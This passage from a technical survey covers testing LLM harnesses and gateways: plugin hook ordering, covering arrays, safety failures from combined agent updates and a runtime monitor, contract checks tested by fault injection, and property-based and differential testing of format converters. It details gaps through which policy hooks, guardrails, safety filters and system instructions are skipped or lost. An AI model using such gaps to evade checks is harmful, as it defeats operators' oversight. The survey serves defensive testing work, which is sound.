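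The third case involved Ensemble, an OpenCode plugin that lets several agents share a message board. Its documentation says that lookups return only members that haven't shut down. But the running plugin used a cached list of members, so an agent that had shut down could still read new items. After a restart, Ensemble checked the stored status and refused the agent access. That refusal is correct if an agent has to rejoin explicitly, but if resuming an agent is meant to bring it back automatically, the cached list is right and the refusal is the fault.

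### Designs that depend less on order

The researchers suggest five questions for anyone assessing a harness. Does the decision happen before every covered action? Does the check apply to every kind of request it should? Does the information it uses last long enough? Do all the components interpret that information the same way? And who can change the order, the saved approvals or the stored information?

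DeepSeek Harness's plugin framework, Cordis, records how to undo every change a plugin makes to its shared environment, so removing the plugin also removes its effects. In *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026) describe this design and prove that several plugins' changes can be undone in any order if the changes are independent. Independence requires, among other things, that *f* ∘ *g* = *g* ∘ *f* for any change *f* by one plugin and *g* by another, so their order makes no observable difference.

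Adding callbacks to the end of a first-answer chain doesn't satisfy this condition. The harness consults the policy service on edits if Governance is registered before Tool Approval, but not if it is registered after. Cordis can also manage dependencies that plugins declare, but these two declare none. The repair that makes Tool Approval wait for Governance adds the missing dependency.

Another solution is to combine the answers in a way that ignores order. Anthropic's Claude Code runs all the hooks that match a tool call in parallel. If they disagree, it uses the strictest answer, ranked from "deny" through "defer" and "ask" to "allow". A hook that asks the operator therefore can't keep a policy hook from blocking the call, whichever hook is listed first.

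Claude Code also has two kinds of hook, which differ in the same way as the OpenCode designs. A PreToolUse hook runs before every tool call, with one minor exception, while a PermissionRequest hook runs mainly when Claude Code is about to ask for permission. A policy check that used only PermissionRequest hooks could miss actions the operator had already approved. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a PreToolUse hook that blocks an action overrides rules that allow it. In the study, Anthropic's Hookify plugin checked both shell commands that followed a saved approval and blocked the one that would have deleted files.

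PreToolUse hooks still have gaps. If a user mentions a file with the "@" symbol, Claude Code normally inserts its contents into the prompt without a tool call, so no PreToolUse hook runs. Anthropic tells users to block such files with a separate rule. Also, if a hook relies on a tool server that isn't connected, Claude Code reports an error and lets the action continue.

OpenClaw, a harness outside the study, runs hooks in an ordered chain but lets plugins declare their priority. According to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, a request for the operator's approval doesn't end the chain, so a later hook can still block the action. A block does end the chain, which prevents the action but also means that later hooks don't evaluate the call. OpenClaw runs a separate tier of trusted policies before all ordinary hooks, but policies in that tier from installed plugins still run in the order the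 plugins loaded.

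## Testing combinations of components that are safe alone

An engineer who doesn't know which components conflict may have to test far more combinations than the plugin study in the previous section covered. Ten independent on/off settings produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) configurations, and each additional setting doubles that number.

Combinatorial testing uses a small set of configurations that together include every combination of values for any small group of settings. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give the example of a word processor with ten formatting settings, such as bold and underline, that can each be on or off. Testing every configuration takes 1,024 tests, but 13 are enough to include every combination of any three settings.

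### How a covering array works

The set of tests is a covering array, a table with a row for each test and a column for each setting. If the array has strength *t*, any *t* columns contain every combination of those settings' values at least once. For three on/off settings, which in a gateway might be streaming, masking and caching, four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Streaming | Masking | Caching |
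|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. But no test turns on all three settings, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

The word processor's ten settings form 120 possible trios, and each trio has eight combinations of on and off, which makes 960 combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, one for each trio. Eight tests would be enough if no combination were repeated, but some repetition is unavoidable, and the array in the guide has 13 tests.

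Covering arrays avoid more tests as the number of settings grows. A panel with 34 switches has 17 billion configurations, yet 33 tests cover every trio and 85 cover every group of four. For *n* settings with *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover every group of *t* settings is proportional to *vᵗ* log *n*, so it rises slowly with the number of settings but quickly with the number of values or the group size. An Android phone in the guide has 172,800 configurations and needs 29 tests for pairs, 137 for trios and 625 for groups of four. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including NIST's ACTS.

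### How many settings a fault usually needs

An array of strength three is a good choice only if few faults depend on more than three settings. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on this from several kinds of software. The table gives the share of failures that a given number of variables, or fewer, could trigger.

| Software | One | Two | Three | Four | Most variables in any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
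| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Network security products | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |

Testing pairs of variables would have been nearly enough for the medical devices but could have missed 38% of the failures in network security products. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, last updated in 2025, all or nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables, and the vast majority of faults involved three or fewer.

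For gateways, this evidence is encouraging but indirect. Kuhn and colleagues call it "not conclusive", and NIST warns that even high-strength arrays can't guarantee finding every defect. The data also come from failures that someone noticed, and a guardrail that silently stops running may never be reported.

Some of the LiteLLM faults depended on only a few conditions. For example, a model's output guardrail failed to run when the reply wasn't streamed and only the model's settings named the guardrail. A test set that covered every pair of settings would have included a failing case, provided its designers had listed both conditions.

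### What a covering array leaves to the tester

To catch a fault, a tester needs both a test that includes the failing case and a test oracle, the rule for deciding whether a result is wrong. The easiest oracle that Kuhn and colleagues describe is to check for crashes. That check would have missed the fault in which LiteLLM skipped the model's guardrail, because LiteLLM still returned a normal reply. An oracle that checked whether the guardrail ran would have caught this fault but not LiteLLM's empty scans, where the guardrails did run.

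The array also contains only the values that the tester lists. Triggering the Starlette flaw required a malformed Host header, which a list of gateway settings is unlikely to include. An ordinary array also doesn't vary the order of events, and in DeepSeek's harness that order determined whether policy checks ran. Kuhn and colleagues describe a separate kind, the sequence-covering array, for faults that depend on order.

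Deleting tests that contain impossible combinations can also remove valid combinations that no other test covers. In one of the guide's examples, deleting two tests because Internet Explorer doesn't run on Linux or Apple's OS X would have removed the only test of Linux with IPv6, the newer internet protocol. To avoid this, ACTS lets the tester specify impossible combinations before it builds the array.

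### Updates that fail only together

Some agents rewrite parts of their own harness as they gain experience, which creates new combinations to test. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested updates to such an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools.

Suppose a rule lets members of an authorized group use any bank account stored in an agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Bob can use the account only after both updates, because the first authorizes him and the second provides the account.

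To find failures like this, the researchers took a user request and two updates to different components, and ran four configurations: the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. A case was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each update alone kept it safe and able to do the task. An eligible case counted as a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates.

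The researchers also inspected the tool calls and their effects for evidence that the unsafe behavior depended on both updates. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so a violation in the joint run could have happened by chance. Inspection reduces the risk of mistaking such a violation for an effect of combining the updates, but less reliably than many repeated runs would.

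Published methods for improving agents generated the updates, and nobody wrote them to cause harm or attacked the agent. The model throughout was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025.

| Benchmark | Cases | Eligible | Unsafe only with both updates | Share of eligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

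The researchers then tested trios of updates in all eight combinations. They found 15 failures among 138 eligible trios on AgentDojo and 3 among 578 on Agent Security Bench. In all 18 failures, each update was safe alone and every pair was safe, so a tester who stopped at pairs would have approved these trios. Agent-SafetyBench produced only nine eligible trios, too few for a useful test.

### Why the three rates aren't comparable

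The researchers built each set of cases differently. All 600 AgentDojo cases use variants of a single banking request to calculate a refund. They all combine the same new tool with one of ten other updates, so that tool could account for most or all of the 22 failures.

The Agent-SafetyBench rate is the highest but also the least certain. Even if its 11 eligible cases were independent, 2 failures would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

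On Agent Security Bench, the researchers used 47 ordinary tasks for ten agents in fields such as finance and medicine. They gave each agent one tool that could take a consequential action, such as shutting down a system, and left out tasks that might authorize that action. In an initial screening, they also discarded 61 of 235 sets of updates because an update alone led the agent to use the new tool. As a result, 91% of the cases they ran were eligible, compared with 26% on AgentDojo and 6% on Agent-SafetyBench. The screening and the wider range of tasks may both have lowered the failure rate.

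Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common these failures are in deployed agents. Their results are stronger evidence that ordinary updates can interact badly than that the rates of 1% or 18% would hold in deployment. Newer models might also behave differently from Qwen3-32B.

### Checking only the combinations in use

Retesting every combination after each update soon becomes impractical. If an agent keeps *n* versions of each of three components, there are 3*n*² pairs and *n*³ trios of different components to test. With ten versions each, that makes 1,300 combinations, and one more version of any one component adds 120.

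Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations as the agent uses them. Their monitor keeps a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. The items are versions of the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, and each link joins versions that have interacted or plausibly could. When an update arrives, the monitor looks for possible interactions only among nearby items, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. If every item on a link is in use when the agent is about to act, the monitor checks the action before it takes effect.

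| Benchmark | Failures without monitoring | Failures with every action checked | Failures with the monitor | Actions the monitor checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 1 of 157 | 2 of 157 (1.3%) | 33.6% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 20.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 0 of 1,243 | 1 of 1,243 (0.08%) | 24.6% |

The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures, while checking every action stopped 42. The monitor added 20 to 33 seconds per task, while checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds. Two existing methods that test updates before the agent adopts them left more failures, six and eight on AgentDojo. These methods can miss an interaction that none of their test requests triggers.

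These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice, because it checked actions against the same safety criterion that the benchmark used for scoring. A company deploying an agent would have to write its own criterion, which would be wrong about some actions. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the monitor checks at the right moments than of whether it can recognize harm. It also covered only the pairs of updates, not the 18 failures that needed three.

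With the monitor, the agent completed 59.2% of the eligible AgentDojo tasks, about the same as when every action was checked. But the study gives no completion rate for the agent with both updates and no monitor, so it is unclear how many tasks the monitor kept the agent from completing.

### Scanning for risky pairs without running them

Comparing what components can do takes less work. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, the add-ons that users install to give an agent new abilities. One skill might read files and another send data over the internet. An agent with both could send private files to an outsider, though neither skill could do so alone.

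The researchers listed ten forbidden combinations of abilities and scanned 1,520 skills from a public registry. The 651 skills that contained none of the combinations form 211,575 pairs. The scanner flagged 22.25% of those pairs.

Most of the warnings were false alarms. A person reviewed a sample of 200 with help from two language models, and the results implied that 18.2% of the warnings were real risks. The scanner searches for words and code that suggest an ability, so it can list an ability that a skill doesn't have. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the pairs are risky, which relies on an extra assumption about how warnings overlap.

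Zhang and colleagues counted violations an agent actually committed, whereas this scan counts opportunities for violations. The scan can cover hundreds of thousands of pairs, which would be impractical if each pair required four agent runs. But it finds only the ten combinations on its list, and someone has to review its warnings.

### A contract for each component

Engineers can specify what each component must pass on to the next, instead of searching for bad combinations. *Continuity* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) does this with contracts, which build on the assume-guarantee reasoning in the first section. In its example, a policy gateway approves a transfer of 5,000 from account 17 to "merchant 9", based on a verified invoice. "Merchant 9" is an alias, so an adapter has to replace it with an actual bank account before the payment can go out.

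| Part of the contract | What it specifies | For the payment adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | What must be true of the input | The gateway has approved the payment |
| Guarantees | What will be true of the output | The destination is an actual account |
| Preserved fields | What the component must not change | The amount and the account that pays |
| Transformations | What it may change, and how to verify the change | The destination, if a trusted directory confirms it |

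Suppose the adapter is faulty or compromised and substitutes the wrong account. Several common checks would still pass:

| Check | What it confirms | Does it stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's digital signature | The adapter produced this request | No |
| A list of permitted tools | The agent may make payments | No |
| A permit issued after the adapter runs | Nobody has changed the request since | No |
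| A signed statement from the directory | This account belongs to merchant 9 | Yes |

The permit can even make the problem worse, because it certifies the wrong account as approved. Nothing proves that the account in the final request belongs to the merchant in the original request.

In Continuity, the directory signs a statement that links the alias to an account. A verifier, separate from the adapter, checks that the statement contains the alias the gateway approved and the account the adapter supplied. It also checks that the statement applies to this task and hasn't expired. A compromised adapter can't pass these checks with the wrong account, because it can't forge the directory's signature.

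Contracts also protect information that later decisions need. Suppose a company allows payments to accounts from verified invoices but not to accounts from web pages. If a component drops the source label, the two kinds of request can look identical, and giving both the same answer will be wrong for one of them. Zheng and Yang prove this in general and conclude that a later component must recover the missing information from a trustworthy source, refuse both requests, or risk accepting a bad one. The Airlock plugin had this problem when it restarted without its labels.

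### Faults injected at the boundaries

Zheng and Yang tested Continuity by fault injection, deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the rest catches the fault. They defined 32 classes of fault, including lost source labels, altered amounts, expired approvals, repeated requests and routes that avoid the final check. They tried 20 variations of each class in each of four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), making 2,560 attack instances.

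The researchers tested Continuity without a language model. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and supplied the harmful action directly, so a model's refusal could not be counted as a success for Continuity.

| Protection | Attack instances that caused harm |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A list of permitted tools | 100% |
| A policy check at the gateway | 96.9% |
| A policy check that also verifies data sources | 84.4% |
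| A single-use permit for the final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway checks and a permit together | 65.6% |
| Continuity | 0% |

The strongest incomplete configuration checked the request at the gateway and again at the end, but didn't verify what happened in between. The payment example exploits this gap.

Continuity also completed all 700 legitimate tasks. Each one required the adapter to replace an alias, so Continuity didn't achieve its score by forbidding every change. Another 200 tasks relied on unvalidated outside data, and Continuity held these back and asked for further approval.

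The researchers then removed Continuity's checks one at a time, trying all 128 combinations of fault and setting each time. Without the contracts' rules on preserved fields, transformations and outputs, 24 combinations caused harm. When Continuity ignored the directory's statements, 8 did. Removing the check that stops a component from increasing its own authority made no difference, because other checks caught the same faults.

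The zero is weaker evidence than it would be from 2,560 independent attempts, because the 20 variations of each case change details such as names and amounts but repeat the same fault. The test is closer to 128 separate cases. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, built both Continuity and the test suite. They designed the faults to test the obligations Continuity enforces, and wrote the weaker configurations themselves instead of testing existing products. A perfect score therefore mainly confirms that Continuity does what they intended. Faults designed by someone else would be a harder test.

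Continuity's guarantees also hold only if the components it relies on are sound, including the directory, the verifier and the services that issue permissions. If the directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9, the payment will pass Continuity's checks and go to that account. Every route to a harmful action must also pass through the final check, a property called complete mediation that gateways have often lacked.

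The prototype is not yet ready for production use. It can verify only one kind of security-relevant change, aliases, while a real system might also have to verify currency conversions or changes of message format. Nobody has proved that the code matches the mathematical model. The checks are fast, with a median of 7.17 milliseconds for the whole process, excluding network delays and permanent storage.

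### Unforeseen interactions and broken contracts

Contracts might not have stopped Bob, because adding him to the group and storing the bank account were both legitimate changes that could each have been made without breaking one. Continuity would have blocked his access only if someone had written a rule about who could use that account. Zhang and colleagues' comparison can find the problem without anyone predicting the interaction, but it needs a request that involves both updates and a safety criterion that treats Bob's access as a violation.

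That comparison does not suit the payment fault, because an adapter that sends money to the wrong account is unsafe by itself, so the case would be ineligible. An ordinary test could find the fault only if it included an affected payment and the tester knew the correct account. Continuity checks every payment as it happens, including those that no tester anticipated.

The plugin failures in DeepSeek's harness are also closer to a broken contract. If the harness had required proof of a policy decision before applying any edit, it would have refused the unchecked edits regardless of plugin load order.

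LiteLLM's empty scans would be harder for Continuity to catch. Continuity verifies a signed list of the material that the model receives, but relies on the software around the model to make that list complete. If that software overlooked the conversation, as LiteLLM's text extractor did, the signature on the incomplete list would still be valid.

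## Property-based testing of format converters and gateways

A covering array specifies which combinations of values to test, but the tester still has to list the values. In property-based testing, the tester states a rule, called a property, that must hold for every valid input. A program then generates inputs and checks whether any of them break the rule. This suits format converters because nobody can list every possible conversation, but a tester can easily state a rule such as "the converted request keeps all the text".

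No LLM gateway or format converter is known to publish property-based tests. In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) audited 462 test files from 11 open-source projects, including LiteLLM, Portkey, Bifrost and LLM-Rosetta, and found none. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from other software and from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues checked generated requests against general rules.

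### Finding a failing input and shrinking it

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented a property-based testing tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. Suppose a programmer believes that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and then joining them. QuickCheck tests this claim on randomly generated pairs of lists, stopping after 100 pairs or at the first failure. In the paper's example, the first pair is [2] and [-2, 1]. Joining and then reversing gives [1, -2, 2], while reversing and then joining gives [2, 1, -2], so the claim is false. The code that produces the lists is called the generator, and the pair that disproves the claim is called a counterexample.

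*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) states the goal of property-based testing as ∀*x* ∈ *X*: *pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)). For a converter *f*, *X* is the set of possible requests, *pre*(*x*) means that request *x* is valid, and *P* is the rule that the request and its converted form must satisfy. The test tries only a sample of *X*, so passing it is evidence that the rule holds but does not prove it.

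Random counterexamples can be large. If a converter loses something from a generated conversation of 40 messages, the programmer has to work out which message triggered the loss. Andy Gill, an early QuickCheck user, added a function that lists smaller versions of a failing value, so that QuickCheck could search for one that still failed.

Hypothesis, the Python library that MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds presented in *Hypothesis* (2019), simplifies failing inputs automatically. It simplifies the sequence of random choices behind the input, runs the generator again, and keeps smaller inputs that still fail (MacIver and Donaldson, *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*, 2020). Every candidate comes from the generator, so if the generator always pairs a tool call with its result, the reduced conversation will too. Deleting messages directly could separate the two, and the request might then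 fail for an unrelated reason.

### Message types that the generator rarely produces

A program can pass a hundred random tests and still be poorly tested if the inputs are too simple. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. Short lists are more likely to be sorted by chance, so only 19 of the 100 tests used a list with more than one element. When they tested a more complicated program, over 95% of the cases were trivial. A better generator reduced the share to 20–25%. They warn of a "false sense of security", because QuickCheck, their testing tool, doesn't measure how much of the program its tests exercise.

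Rare message types cause the same difficulty in testing a converter. If 1% of generated requests contain a tool result stored as a list, 100 independent tests have a 37% chance of including none (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a fault needs two features that each appear independently in 5% of requests, the same 100 tests have a 78% chance of never combining them. A tester can make rare types more frequent, but only if the generator includes them. A generator that put only text blocks in Anthropic messages would never have exposed LiteLLM's unscanned tool results.

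Generated requests also have to be valid. Liu and colleagues used a covering array of 14 features to generate 357 different Anthropic requests, of which 51 passed an offline check against Anthropic's documented rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only 13 of those 51. Half of the 38 rejected requests contained placeholders for encrypted reasoning, which a test generator can't produce convincingly, and another 15 set two sampling controls at once. Filtering out invalid requests may also have removed feature combinations that the array covered.

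### Four kinds of rule

Programmers can use established patterns to write properties. The table illustrates four of these patterns with faults that LiteLLM has since fixed. There is no evidence that property-based testing found any of these faults.

| Kind of property | Example of a rule | LiteLLM fault that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Masking a text and then restoring it gives the original text | Presidio's integration saved text from the wrong positions, so names were lost |
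| Invariant | Request text that reaches the model also reaches the guardrail | Guardrails received no text from Responses requests |
| Agreement with a simple model | A caller gets answers only from models on their permitted list | Fallbacks used models that the caller's key didn't cover |
| Metamorphic relation | Turning streaming off doesn't change which output guardrails run | A model's guardrail ran on streamed replies but not ordinary ones |

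Ding defines a lossless round trip for LLM-Rosetta as *from_A*(*to_A*(*x*)) ≡ *x* for every valid request *x* in provider A's format. The function *to_A* converts the request to the common format, and *from_A* converts it back. The symbol ≡ means that the two requests have the same structure and contents, ignoring field order and insignificant whitespace. This is a property in QuickCheck's sense, but LLM-Rosetta's published tests check it on a fixed set of requests.

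A successful round trip back to the same provider is also weak evidence that conversion to a different one works. A provider-specific field that LLM-Rosetta sets aside and restores could survive the round trip even though another provider would never receive it. Testing a round trip through another provider's format requires a converter in each direction, and 10 of the 14 conversion routes that Liu and colleagues studied had no reverse converter.

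Testing an invariant doesn't require a reverse converter, but the tester must be able to observe what the invariant describes. LiteLLM's response headers, for example, list the guardrails that ran but not the text they received. Naziri and colleagues call this problem low observability and found that it particularly affects tests of whole systems.

The Responses failure also illustrates a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the results of two related runs should compare. LiteLLM describes the repaired guardrails as treating Responses text "the same way they already do for chat completions". A tester can therefore send the same conversation in both formats and check that the verdicts match, without knowing in advance what either should be.

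### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Comparing a program with a simpler one can expose assumptions its author never noticed. Claessen and Hughes compared a complicated logic prover with a more straightforward one and found three bugs, all caused by unjustified assumptions about the input, such as that no clause would be empty.

Comparing a program's output with a second program's is useful only if the second doesn't make the same mistakes. Hughes, in *How to Specify it!*, considers testing a list-reversing function against a second function that predicts the result. The second function is no easier to write than the first, and the programmer is likely to repeat any errors. For a gateway, a list of the models each key may use is a better reference because it is much simpler than the routing code.

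Existing tests can preserve mistakes too. Liu and colleagues found 41 kinds of change that converters made to requests in the four best-tested projects in their audit. The projects' own unit tests treated the changed output as correct for 26 of them. Properties derived from these tests would accept the same changes.

LiteLLM's unit tests check that the gateway converts a system instruction in the middle of a conversation into a user message. The message keeps the text but loses the authority of a system instruction. The conversion is deliberate, so before a test can classify it as a fault, someone has to decide whether the gateway must preserve only the text or also its authority.

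A generator can also contain the same mistake as the code. LLM-Rosetta lost pasted images because its code used the wrong field name. If a programmer had copied that name into the generator, the tests could have passed while users' images were still being lost.

### Model replies that vary between runs

Property-based testing usually relies on the same input giving the same result each time. Language models don't guarantee this, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness. If a model follows an instruction 95% of the time, a test that requires it to comply on 100 different inputs has only a 0.6% chance of passing, even when the gateway works perfectly. Shrinking the failing input wouldn't help, because the failure happened by chance.

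Testers can avoid the problem by checking the gateway without a real model. Liu and colleagues sent converted requests to a local mock server, which let them inspect what a provider would have received. Their suite of 4,998 test runs takes 11 seconds and produces identical output each time. To test streaming, they used fixed replies, as in the plugin study, and required that the streamed pieces add up to the complete reply.

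This doesn't work if the converter runs on a provider's own servers and the tester can't see the converted request. Liu and colleagues tested Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint for Gemini by running each probe ten times on live models. They designed the probes so that the expected behavior would appear in at least nine of the ten trials if the request was intact and in at most three if it was altered. Google's service passed 10 of 11 probes. It failed the other because it kept only the last of two system messages, which would be a safety failure if the first contained the developer's restrictions.

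### Faults that need a sequence of operations

Some rules fail only after several operations. In stateful testing, the tester defines the available operations, and the tool generates both their order and their values. According to Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*, the tester can also specify when an operation is allowed and list invariants to check after every step.

The documentation's main example compares a database with a simple in-memory dictionary. Hypothesis saves, deletes and looks up values in both and checks that they agree. If a programmer removes the line that deletes values from the dictionary, Hypothesis reduces the failure to a short program that creates a key and a value, saves them, deletes them and compares the results. The fault here is in the dictionary, which is the reference, so a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong.

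LiteLLM's old budget check shows why tests need to run sequences of operations. A fallback from a free model to a paid one was a fault only if the user had already spent their allowance, so testing each operation alone would miss it. In a sequence test, an invariant that forbids paid calls after the allowance runs out would fail at the fallback. But a test that performs one operation at a time would still miss simultaneous fallbacks that together exceed a cap.

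### Generated requests on real converters

Liu and colleagues' checker, isloss, applies 27 rules to the original and converted versions of a conversation. The rules cover, for example, who wrote each message, whether tool calls still match their results and whether a failed tool is still marked as failed. The inputs come from a covering array instead of a random generator, but the rules are much like the properties in a property-based test.

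The researchers ran the 51 requests through six converters on 14 routes. In 127 of the 685 completed conversions (18.5%), the output passed an offline validity check but had silently lost or changed information about the prompt, roles or tools that the target format could have kept. The rate was almost the same (18.7%) for the 13 requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted. It was lower for recorded requests from real coding agents, at 4 of 98 conversions (4.1%), but those conversions came from only seven different requests. Neither 18.5% nor 4.1% is a reliable estimate for everyday traffic.

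Some of the losses would matter for safety. Gemini's format can mark a tool call as failed, but some converters dropped the marker. When the researchers removed it in a live test, two Gemini models went from responding correctly in all 30 trials to responding correctly in none. The researchers also found a proxy that turned off Gemini's safety filters without logging the change.

None of the 51 requests included a system instruction mid-conversation, so the researchers tested this case separately. In the test, an agent lists some files, a system instruction then forbids further use of the command line, and the user asks the agent to delete a file.

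| Converter | What happened to the instruction | Effect on the model's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel AI SDK 5, LLM-Rosetta | Kept | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused in 11 of 11 trials |
| Vercel AI SDK 7, claude-code-proxy | Request rejected with an error | No request reached a model |
| LiteLLM | Turned into a user message | Refusals continued in five of six combinations of model and position |
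| @musistudio/llms | Deleted | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite refused in 0 of 11 trials |

A general rule that converters must preserve instructions would cover this case, but only a test containing this kind of instruction can show that a converter breaks the rule.

To measure the accuracy of the checker, Isloss, the researchers had language-model agents plant faults based on providers' documentation, without access to the checker's code. Isloss found 95 of 125 faults (76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 permitted changes. A plain comparison with a correct conversion found 124 of the faults but flagged 15 permitted changes, and testers usually don't have a correct conversion to compare with. By October 15, 2026, maintainers had fixed seven of the 26 problems the researchers reported.

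### Rules taken from a web service's schema

Schemathesis generates tests from a web service's schema, a machine-readable description of the requests the service accepts and the replies it gives. It also derives the properties it checks from the schema and the HTTP standard (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021, *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas*). For example, a reply must have a status code that the schema lists, and a request for a deleted item must fail. A tester can also check for leaks by having one user create a private item and another try to retrieve it.

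The researchers compared Schemathesis with seven other tools on 16 open-source web services, running each tool 30 times per service. With all its checks on, Schemathesis reported 755 defects in 14 of the services. On each service, it found 1.4 to 4.5 times as many defects as the next-best tool, and on four services it was the only tool to find any.

The total includes 436 unexpected status codes but only 111 internal server errors. Some of the status-code reports might require changing the schema rather than the service. These mismatches can still matter, for example if an undocumented code makes a guardrail block look like an outage.

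Schemathesis usually reports one reduced example per defect, while another tool averaged 1,276 reports per defect on one service. However, Schemathesis stops soon after finding a failing input, on the assumption that the programmer will fix the fault and run the test again. A single run can therefore miss defects that another run would find. Schemathesis's developers ran the evaluation themselves, but they published the materials needed to repeat it.

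None of the 16 services was an LLM gateway. Checks based only on a schema would also miss many of the failures in earlier sections. For example, when LiteLLM's guardrails received empty text, the client could still get a valid reply.

### Language models that write the tests

Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, instructed Claude Code to read a Python module and its documentation, propose properties the code is meant to have, and test them with Hypothesis. If a test failed, the agent decided whether the code or the test was wrong, then reported the bug or revised the test.

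The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, to examine 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and wrote 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on an automated ranking, 18 were valid and 17 were also worth reporting.

The true share of valid reports was probably below 56%, because the sample excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. The reviewers also often disagreed before discussing their verdicts, and the margin of error runs from 42% to 70%. Each report cost $5.56, or about $10 per valid bug.

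The agent found real violations of these kinds of property. A function in an Amazon Web Services toolkit broke a round trip. It was meant to split a dictionary into pieces that could be put back together, but it kept returning the first piece. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, broke an invariant by sometimes returning negative samples from a distribution that allows none. The maintainers of both projects accepted fixes.

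Naziri and colleagues provide more independent evidence. They tested the same agent, with small changes to its instructions, on ten programs, including compilers, databases and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's recent reports. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, fixed 23 and rejected three. Most of the bugs were wrong results, which a test that only detects crashes would miss.

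Of the agent's tests, 78% checked a property stated in the documentation. Documentation is a good source of rules, but it can be wrong or incomplete. In the earlier study, the agent reported that a date library sometimes placed Easter on a day other than Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was intended because calendars differ. An agent testing LiteLLM might similarly read that a default guardrail runs "on every request" and report that pass-through endpoints break the rule. A person would then have to decide whether to change the code or the documentation. Claessen and Hughes found that errors were split roughly evenly among the generator, the specification and the program. They considered specification errors worth finding because such errors show that someone has misunderstood the code.

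## Protocol fuzzing and comparison of implementations

Property-based tests need rules, and for many features of LLM formats nobody has written the rules down. Web server testers have a similar problem, and one solution is differential testing, which means sending the same message to several implementations and examining where their results differ. Testers often combine it with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated or altered inputs, including malformed ones.

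Liu and colleagues looked for differential tests in the same 11 converter and gateway projects and found none. The best evidence for the method comes from HTTP, where a front server and a back server can interpret the same request differently. Researchers have also tested web APIs and software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools.

### Generating messages and following a session

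Fuzzing began as a search for crashes. According to *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors with fuzzing, early fuzzers fed random inputs to programs such as Unix utilities. Like a property-based test, a fuzzer needs a generator and a test oracle.

Some generators mutate recorded messages, and others build new ones from a description of the protocol. *MultiFuzz* (2025) explains that mutated messages may not meet a protocol's constraints and that an accurate description can be hard to obtain. Gray-box fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input runs and mutate the inputs that reach new code.

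A server's response can depend on earlier messages. In SMTP, the protocol for sending email, a server accepts the text of an email only after the client has named a sender and a recipient. A fuzzer that ignores this order mostly tests how the server rejects messages. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) describes a classic solution, a state model that specifies which messages each stage of a session allows.

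The fuzzer *StateAFL* (Natella, 2021) infers a state model from a server's memory allocations and network operations, which saves the work of writing one by hand. It did about as well as fuzzers customized for particular protocols, and sometimes better. But *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (2024) concludes that most stateful fuzzers suit only particular targets and that a general one is still far away.

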